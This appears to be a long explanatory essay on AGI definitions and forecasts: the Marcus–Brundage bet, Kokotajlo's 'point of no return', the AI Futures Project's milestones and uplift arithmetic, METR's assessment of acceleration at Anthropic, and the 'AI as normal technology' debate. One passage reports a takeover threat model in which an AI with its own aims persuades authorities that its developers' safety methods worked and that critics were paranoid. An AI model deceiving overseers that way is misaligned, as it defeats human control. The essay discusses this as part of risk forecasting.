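Brockman is right that the method of storage shouldn't matter. But ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence that notes are still a poor substitute for memory, because Astra's score fell by 37 percentage points when it had only its own notes to rely on. A new employee learns a lot in the first few months without having to write it down. Short tests can't show whether a model with good notes and a search tool can do as well over the same period.

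### Ten tasks and a bet

Some people have tried to agree in advance on what would count. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, made a bet on ten tasks. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, will give $20,000 to charity if AI can do fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027. If it can do eight, Marcus will give $2,000. They agreed that eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks fall into three groups:

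- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text; write short biographies without making anything up; learn almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **The most accomplished people:** write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

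Marcus returned to these criteria when he responded to Huang, according to AGI Society. There is no official count yet, because a panel of judges will decide after the deadline. On the public evidence, AI has probably met two of the ten. One is learning video games. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which was released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The other is formalising proofs, although the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

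Whether AI has passed the scientific discovery task is arguable. The Navier–Stokes solution is the obvious candidate, but the judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a paradigm shift. Several of the remaining tasks depend on reliability, so a model that usually writes accurate biographies doesn't pass if one in ten contains an invented quotation.

The threshold is also higher than it looks. Reaching eight tasks requires at least two of the four hardest, which almost no one can do. A gifted lawyer who could program, and who did all six easier tasks perfectly, would still lose the bet, so falling short of eight would not show that an AI system lacked general intelligence. But AI could reach eight through mathematics and science without ever writing a decent novel.

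Marcus and Brundage's rules also allowed some tailoring, with perhaps a million dollars' worth of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task, though they ruled out ten completely separate systems. Those rules would allow giving Astra a better memory for ARC-AGI-3.

### Words and facts

Some of these disputes are only about what a word means, because both sides could make the same predictions about how Astra would do on any task. The disputes over Hawking, the look-up table and which people to compare AI with are mostly of this kind. But people who disagree about whether Astra could supervise a building project, or learn a trade from six months of practice, predict different results.

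Disputes about what "AGI" means tend to get worse as AI improves. One commenter on *AGI is Here* compares this to asking "Which way is my house?", which has a simple answer from across the city but makes little sense when you're standing in the garden. If AGI were 40 years away, it would hardly matter that one definition put it three years before another. Now that AI meets some definitions and not others, the choice of definition decides whether AGI has already arrived. We should therefore expect loud disagreement if AI is near the boundary, and that disagreement doesn't show that progress has stalled.

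The word also has practical effects. *AGI is Here* was meant to wake people up to the risks by announcing AGI. But Todd fears that if people hear that AGI has come and find the world much as it was, they may conclude that AGI was never a big deal.

Todd prefers to reserve the term "AGI" for AI that can do almost everything a skilled person can, because he expects the consequences to change at about that point. An AI with large gaps in its abilities is a tool that makes its users more productive, while one without them could work independently, which would be more like adding people to the workforce. A company could get some evidence of which kind it has by giving the AI a month-long project and telling the staff not to help.

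## Milestones in the automation of AI research

An AI system could have large gaps in its abilities and still be very good at developing better AI. It might be bad at supervising a builder but able to write code, design experiments and train a successor with fewer gaps. Some forecasters therefore focus on when AI can greatly speed up AI research, rather than on general ability or economic growth, because a lot could then happen quickly inside a few companies.

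The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has developed this view in the most detail. The view grew partly out of Kokotajlo's earlier complaint that people were using economic growth to measure AI timelines.

### Losing control before growth speeds up

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), objected to growth tests like Cotra's and Christiano's. Faster growth and humanity's loss of control over AI would both be delayed effects of AI's abilities, with growth delayed while firms adopted the technology. The two might require different abilities and have different delays, so there is little reason to expect them to arrive together.

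Kokotajlo wanted to forecast the "point of no return", which *The date of AI Takeover* defines as the day when people trying to reduce the risks from AI lose most of their power to do so. This could happen years before an AI governs anything. Suppose a company has safely contained a superhuman AI, but nobody knows how to align such a system with what people want. Rivals are about to build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. By Kokotajlo's definition, the point of no return has already passed, even if economic statistics haven't changed.

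This could happen before growth speeds up, partly because new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace an office worker, but it might be worth the price to a political faction that needs a brilliant strategist. Running it for a year would cost $365 million, which is too small to notice in a world economy of about $100 trillion.

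Another reason is that speeding up the whole economy takes time, because companies have to design products, build factories and displace established firms. Cortés, by contrast, conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with aims of its own might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade the authorities that its developers' safety methods had worked and that the critics were paranoid.

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism to show that power can shift long before growth accelerates. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. The example is a weaker guide to AI, because the AI that could seize power and the AI that could raise growth may well be the same system. Europe's warships and the steam engines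 that later raised growth were separate technologies. Kokotajlo also warns against relying heavily on the comparison.

Christiano still expected growth to speed up first. According to Kokotajlo's later review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the essay's online forum version, Christiano replied that companies can develop and release AI products much faster than they could earlier technologies. They would therefore have months or years to put each generation of AI to work, and the economy would accelerate before anyone built substantially better AI. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't significantly change his position.

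Events since then support part of each view. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, so companies can clearly sell new AI quickly. But better models now come out every few months and American economic growth still looks ordinary, so Christiano's window may be too short for faster growth to show up.

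Kokotajlo argues that economic growth won't speed up noticeably until AI has automated an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then AI might also have the few abilities it needs to take control. This is his answer to the objection that economic effects should come first because there are many more ways to be useful than to seize power. The 30% is a guess, and he accepts that growth could speed up years before the point of no return. His argument is still a good reason not to treat ordinary growth as a sign that the danger is far off.

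The point of no return is hardly easier to date, though. Nobody could measure it at the time, and if people lose their influence gradually, as Kokotajlo thinks they might, there may be no single day when it happens. Forecasters need an earlier milestone that they can observe.

### From coding to superintelligence

One scenario in Kokotajlo's essay suggests looking for milestones in AI research itself. In it, AI tools speed up research, including research on AI tools. By the time the first tools capable of raising growth have spread through the economy, researchers have used them to build several better generations, one of which is dangerous. This could happen quickly because a company can use a better research tool on the day it builds one, without needing customers or a licence, although it does need a great deal of computing power.

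Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that roughly 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out five milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
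| Automated Coder | Replace all the programmers at a leading AI company | Quick, cheap coding of experiments |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also choose and interpret experiments as well as the company's best researcher | AI research without people |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Surpass the best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher | Better research judgement than any human's |
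| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Ability outside AI research |
| Superintelligence | Surpass the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between them and the median professional | Vastly superhuman ability in nearly everything |

A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI doesn't have to be better than people at every programming task. In the project's model, the AI, working alone with 5% of the company's computing power, must get as much coding done as the human coders would without any AI.

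Research requires coding, but it also requires what the project calls research taste, the skill of deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. A company that could write any program instantly would still have limited computing power for experiments, so beyond some point faster coding makes little difference. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so the project treats the superhuman AI researcher, which has both skills, as the start of a new stage.

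The project measures the gaps between researchers in standard deviations. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent AI researcher is nine above. No human population is large enough to contain anyone like that, so the definition is precise but very hard to test.

TED-AI is the first milestone that requires general ability, and it is what the project means by AGI. It could automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely if it had three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. The project describes its method of inferring general ability from research ability as "very rough". This is a weak point because an AI that excels at quick, easily scored experiments on other AIs may not do as well at diplomacy or management.

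Once AI does all the research, each advance could speed up the next. Better AI has better research taste, which speeds up research, but good ideas also get harder to find. Suppose the speed of research takes a year to double the first time. If each further doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the next three take about eight, six and four months, and in theory infinitely many doublings, including the first, would take three years and four months in total. If each takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, the fifth doubling takes about two years.

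In the project's December 2025 median case, the ratio was about 1.2 if only taste improved, and it was below 1 in 38% of simulations. So even these forecasters thought a runaway loop from taste alone was less likely than not. A growing supply of computing power speeds up progress in the full model. In August 2026, however, the project lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from new ideas.

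### Extrapolating uplift

To forecast the Automated Coder, the project needs a quantity whose value people can estimate both for today and for the milestone. In August 2026 it began giving the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

The simple version of the model tracks uplift minus one. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves just the extra speed. If this doubles every *d* months, and uplift has to rise from *u* to *U*, the wait in months is

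*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus one, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

Now suppose that the present uplift is only 1.2x. The extra speed starts at 0.2 and has to grow 95-fold. That takes about 6.6 doublings, or 33 months. Two people who agree about everything except whether AI makes engineers 20% or 100% faster today will therefore give dates a year apart. The other inputs matter too:

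| Uplift now | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 months |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 months | 33 months |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 months |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 2x | 20x | 10 months | 42 months |

The level needed, which the project's fuller model puts at 32x instead of 20x, makes the least difference here. The doubling time matters a lot and is quite uncertain. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, an unusually strong Anthropic model, had arrived ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because colleagues he respects thought progress was slower.

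If employees always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, the estimated doubling time is still correct. But if they exaggerate more as they get more excited about AI, the estimate will be too short.

The extra speed may also stop doubling at a constant rate. In the fuller model, it grows roughly exponentially at first, then faster as AI approaches the milestone. But its growth could slow if the last coding tasks depend on something that improves slowly, such as how much engineers can trust an AI's account of its own work.

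The project also uses two other methods, partly as a check. The older one relies on METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the coding tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR can test this directly, whereas estimates of uplift involve a lot of judgement. But nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, which helped bring forward his median date by more than a year. The forecast also depends on the assumed trend, and in the December 2025 model, replacing a faster-than-exponential curve with an exponential one delayed the milestone by five years. Longer tasks also cost METR far more to create and to have people complete for timing, so it may have to stop measuring when the results would be most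 informative.

The other method uses revenue, which can at least be measured directly. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The project extends this trend to the revenue it expects a company with an Automated Coder to have. That threshold is another guess, and revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers instead of research. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out another complication. Annual growth in the leading companies' combined revenue rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 largely because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold each year, made up more of the total.

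Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same answer. Their agreement is less reassuring because he chose the inputs for each one. The project concedes that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views.

### How much AI speeds up developers

The low estimate of 1.2x comes from experiments. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, recalls that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

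METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first study took 18% less time when they could use AI, a speedup of about 1.2x. The new recruits took 4% less time, a speedup of about 1.04x. Both results were also consistent with AI having no effect.

These figures are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Other developers refused to take part. The participants also used the tools of late 2025 and mostly worked on their own open-source projects, so 1.2x is a cautious estimate for engineers at a leading AI company in August 2026.

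Anthropic's employees report much larger gains, with a median estimate in March 2026 that AI had multiplied their output by four. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks the company to publish basic details, such as the exact question and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had criticised the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. People who can't tell whether AI has made them 20% faster or 20% slower may not be able to tell 2x from 4x either.

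Even if people accurately report how much faster they work with AI, their answers could overstate its effect on research. If programmers write code four times as fast but wait just as long for experiments to finish, the whole project speeds up by much less than a factor of four. People also use AI for extra jobs they would never have done by hand, and doing those quickly isn't worth much. For this reason, METR (2026) asked separately about the speed and the value of people's work in a May survey.

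Kwa estimated the increase in research per person from output rather than opinions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI didn't help with the other half. A standard economic formula, which raises the increase in code to the power of coding's share of the work, gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research per person.

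Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5x, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. If AI also writes 1.8 times as many lines for the same task, the estimate drops to around 2x. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and lines of code are a crude measure. But the calculation suggests the uplift is likely well above 1.2x.

Research also depends on computing power, which doesn't grow just because researchers work faster. Kwa cites AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace of research rises with researcher uplift to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.8x for researchers would then make research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its pace would take an uplift of 3.5x. Someone could therefore describe the same company as eight times, 2.8 times or 1.8 times as fast, depending on whether they meant its code, its researchers or its research.

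### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

METR has also tried to measure the pace of research directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. In November they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

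The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

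Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different explanation in an online thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody attributed this to AI doing the research, because AI agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because it was getting the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. This explanation fits the public data well. METR itself thinks that causes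 other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and most of its evidence that AI has since become the main cause is secret.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a combination of a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and a pace 1.63 times the old one.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In a public document in August, Anthropic said that the speed-up was not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put it just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97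 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, concluded from the findings that Anthropic already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows this because an expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold. The announcement is therefore a forecast from a company with unusually good information,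 and only weak evidence that progress has already doubled.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over that period. But METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should stay near its new pace, but if AI is increasingly doing the research, the pace should keep rising. A single change of pace in one year isn't enough evidence to tell which will happen.

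## The case that capable AI will change the world slowly

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, even if researchers could speed up progress in AI methods as much as they liked.

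Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, though many readers have misunderstood the word. In a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution, which is Karnofsky's standard for transformative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with people who expect an upheaval within a few years mostly about how fast it will come and whether people will stay in control.

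### Four stages with different speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt a standard theory of how innovations spread. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations and laws eventually change to get the full benefit. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
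| Invention | Large language models | Computing costs; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliability; know-how that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Old habits and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising firms; changing laws and norms |

Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes can do serious harm. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but the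 process took over two decades because developers could expand the cars' driving only as far as was safe.

Narayanan's team has tried to measure this problem. A score of 70% could mean that an agent always succeeds at 70% of its tasks, or that it has a 30% chance of failing at any of them. An employer could safely give the first agent the tasks it can do, while the second would need constant checking. The team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Models released in autumn 2026 came too late for the test, so the gap may have narrowed.

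Early adoption figures can also overstate how much people use AI. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about a quarter more productive.

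Adaptation takes longest because no user can do it alone. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the mid-twentieth century even though the drawbacks are obvious.

### Why faster coding hasn't meant much more software

Software engineering is a good test of the theory because AI is very good at coding, engineers have adopted it quickly and few regulations limit its use. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

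Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. If AI did that third instantly and everything else took as long as before, the same team could finish at most 1.5 times as many projects. An increase of 30% is therefore less surprising, because it is more than half of the maximum increase of 50%.

Counting releases may understate the gain, since each could contain more or better features. Whether the other two thirds will stay with people matters more. Narayanan and Kapoor think they will, because as AI takes over routine decisions, competitive advantage comes from the remaining ones, and somebody has to be accountable for the result. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI couldn't learn to do anything people do, including managing other AIs. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing a task, then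 train the next model on the recordings.

theahura thinks this is the only fundamental disagreement left. It is certainly an important one, because an AI that could decide what to build would remove much of the bottleneck. But it wouldn't remove all of it. Narayanan makes much the same point as Yudkowsky did about vaccines: testing a new medical treatment often takes 10 to 15 years, however quickly someone invents it.

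### Why crossing a threshold might change little

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and the bomb affected world politics at once. They expect AGI to be harder to recognize and slower to have effects. The day after a company announced AGI, hospitals, courts and factories would still have the same procedures, staff and legal duties.

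They also think it is a category error to test in a laboratory whether AI "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", because the answer depends partly on what we allow AI to do. An AI can't do everything a medical researcher does unless someone lets it run experiments on patients. This objection is strong against a definition based on actual performance at work, but weaker against Davidson's, which is based on what firms could profitably automate within a year.

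Industries face different obstacles to adopting AI, so even a sudden improvement in AI should reach them at different times. A translation agency might adopt a new model within weeks, while a hospital might wait years for approval. Added together, these changes could look gradual in national statistics.

In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan argued that if the main obstacles lie outside the models, today's models may already be good enough to transform the economy over a couple of decades without further improvement. He therefore agrees with one version of the claim that AGI is already here. On that view, the date AGI arrives is a poor guide to when the transformation will happen.

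Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for a similar view of growth on different grounds in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He expected AGI to blend into the economy's existing growth of roughly 2% a year. He had looked for the effect of computers and the iPhone in GDP figures and couldn't find it, which he explained by saying that even world-changing products spread and improve gradually. He saw AI as a continuation of the automation that has long sustained growth. Patel objected that AGI would be labour itself, rather than another tool for workers to use. If Patel is right, computers and phones are poor precedents for AGI's effect on growth.

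### Electric motors and other precedents

The best-known example of slow diffusion is electricity. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David compared computers with dynamos, which generate electricity, to explain why rapid innovation had done so little for measured productivity. Edison's light bulb dates from 1879, but by 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

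In steam-powered factories, according to History News Network, one huge engine drove a whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked several floors of machinery around it. Owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else gained little. The large gains came when owners redesigned the building around the flow of production, with machines that could have their own motors. They also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the productivity benefits took nearly forty years to appear after Edison's first central power station.

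The delay had two causes, though, and only the second clearly applies to AI. Somebody had to build power stations and lay cables, and owners had to redesign their factories. Most factories hardly used electric power for the first couple of decades, whereas AI reaches customers through computers and networks they already have. The time it took to redesign factories is therefore the better precedent, but it is harder to say how long that would have taken if every owner had had cheap electricity from the beginning.

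Cars also needed other things to change before they could spread. CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* recounts that French and German engineers had an early lead in car design but sold to only a niche market, because there were few good roads and factories made less than one car per worker.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. This is evidence that the dynamo's slow adoption wasn't unusual. But they also found that countries adopted newer technologies faster, so applying the 45-year average to AI would overestimate the delay.

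Their adoption lag also measures how late a technology arrives, not how intensively people use it afterwards. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the gap between rich and poor countries had shrunk for arrival times but grown for intensity of use. AI could therefore reach nearly every country within a few years and still take decades to change how most of them work.

### How early investment hides the gains

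A firm may look less productive while it learns to use a new technology. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, takes its name from this dip in measured productivity and the rise that follows. The dip happens because national accounts count computer purchases as investment but miss much of the work of redesigning a business around them.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output, and it assigns ten of them to reorganise the business around AI. The other 90 produce 90 units, so output per employee falls by 10%. The new procedures the ten develop are valuable, but they aren't counted as output. A few years later, all 100 employees return to ordinary work and produce 130 units. Measured productivity rises by 44%, from 0.9 to 1.3 units per employee, but it is only 30% higher than before the reorganisation began. Part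 of that 30% is the return on the ten employees' work, which was never recorded as an investment.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than the official figure if it had counted the hidden investment associated with computer hardware and software. AI may require similar investment. Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* predicts that firms will spend time checking for AI's errors, meeting legal requirements and coordinating staff, and suggests that adoption may at first make some skilled work less efficient.

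This is a good reason not to dismiss AI just because productivity hasn't surged yet. But a company wasting money on a useless technology would also show an early dip. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to see whether the firms that reorganised first pull ahead of similar firms several years later.

### A billion users in four years

One objection to these precedents is that AI has spread much faster. More than a billion people now use it, about four years after ChatGPT's launch. In *Is AI the most rapidly adopted technology ever?* (Thomas, 2026), Sean Seyer, a historian of technology at the University of Kansas, said it was the fastest-spreading technology his state had seen.

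Narayanan and Kapoor answer that making a product available is different from getting people to use it well. Almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT's "thinking" models, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years, compared with 20% in three years for personal computers, but PCs were expensive and people could try a chatbot for free.

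Later growth has undercut another of their points. In 2025 they observed that ChatGPT had apparently taken another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million, and they inferred that growth had slowed sharply once curious people had tried it. The billion users in 2026 include users of other companies' products, but adoption clearly continued beyond the early enthusiasts.

Firms still make fairly limited use of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a US Census Bureau survey, finds that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that 57% of those used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. In September 2026 the AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, called AI "a rounding error in everyday life". Both sides can cite this period as evidence, because AI became widely available very quickly but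 most organisations hadn't reorganised around it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. The argument is a fair warning against extrapolating from a slow start. The paper also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the job market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

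### Hiring a worker instead of buying a machine

Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker" is a more serious challenge. A factory owner who bought an electric motor had to work out how to rearrange the factory, but if AI could join a firm the way a new employee does, it might spread as fast as firms hire people.

American employers hire about five million people in an ordinary month, so in under three years they make about as many hires as there are jobs. This shows that firms can absorb a great many newcomers without decades of experiments, though it doesn't show how quickly they could expand, because many of the people hired are just moving between employers.

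Software agents have further advantages. They need no new building, and they could do some of the reorganising themselves by reading old files, asking staff how things work and writing the code that connects one system to another. Once one copy had learned a company's procedures, the company could give that knowledge to the others.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they are "extremely skeptical" that agents could bypass careful testing and integration. The history of electricity supports them less than it seems to. Early electric motors brought disappointing returns when factories used them as drop-in replacements for steam engines, but power was a small part of most factories' costs, so a slightly cheaper source of it made little difference. Wages are the largest cost in many offices. An AI that did an employee's whole job for a tenth of the salary would save a great deal even if the office never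 changed its layout or procedures.

Their point about trust is stronger, because an AI's mistakes are harder to predict than an employee's. If a thousand firms used copies of the same model, they could all make the same mistake. Narayanan thinks agents can currently be general-purpose, work in high-stakes settings or work without supervision, but can only do two of the three. A drop-in replacement for a lawyer or a bank manager would need to do all three.

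Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if AI became reliable enough to work without human supervision, society could use law and professional norms to keep people accountable. They acknowledge that this is partly a recommendation, so it isn't safe to treat it as a forecast. A firm that gave up human supervision might undercut its rivals, and governments might be slow to stop it.

Competition could also speed up adoption even if no established firm learns to adapt. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that AI can help improve itself much faster than institutions can adopt it. In "Schumpeterian displacement", named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, new firms get round slow institutions by taking their customers. A new accountancy firm, for example, could design every procedure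 around AI from its first day. Such displacement seems plausible in accountancy or advertising, where customers can switch easily, but much less so in hospitals and courts.

### Effects that don't need wide adoption

The argument about diffusion is weakest where a single organisation can have a large effect. An army doesn't have to wait for customers or persuade thousands of firms to change. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual dynamics. That is a sensible limit for an essay on the economy, but someone who worries mainly about war can't take reassurance from their conclusion.

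AI companies are another exception when they use AI in their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that computing costs and the need for real-world data would still slow them down. They also distinguish recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, from humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argue that none of these would automatically lead to the others. But they concede that if recursive self-improvement happens, it might have some abrupt effects, and their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong.

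In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will test whether agents can do open-ended AI research. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. These tests complement measures of speed like METR's, because an AI could greatly accelerate routine experiments without producing a worthwhile idea of its own.

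### Evidence that would count against each side

A new model's test scores can't settle this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Another year or two of ordinary economic growth wouldn't settle it either, since Kokotajlo also expects growth to stay ordinary until quite late.

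Their view would be hard to defend if employers in several unrelated industries handed whole jobs to AI within a year or two of its becoming reliable, without first redesigning their businesses. It would also count against them if the number of software releases rose nearly as fast as the amount of code, since that would mean AI had sped up deciding what to build and delivering it, as well as writing the code. If many new firms with very few employees took business from large competitors, that would be evidence that slow institutions matter less than they think.

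People who expect companies to adopt AI the way they hire employees should change their minds if agents can reliably do month-long projects and cost far less than employees, but still mostly work as assistants five years later. Without the reliability condition, people who hold this view could attribute any delay to the model's shortcomings.

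## How the forecast date depends on the milestone

Narayanan agrees with one version of the claim that AGI is already here, but expects AI to take a couple of decades to transform the economy, so his date depends on the milestone. Most forecasters likewise have a separate date for each milestone, and the gaps between one forecaster's dates can be wider than the disagreements between forecasters.

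### Two survey questions, 69 years apart

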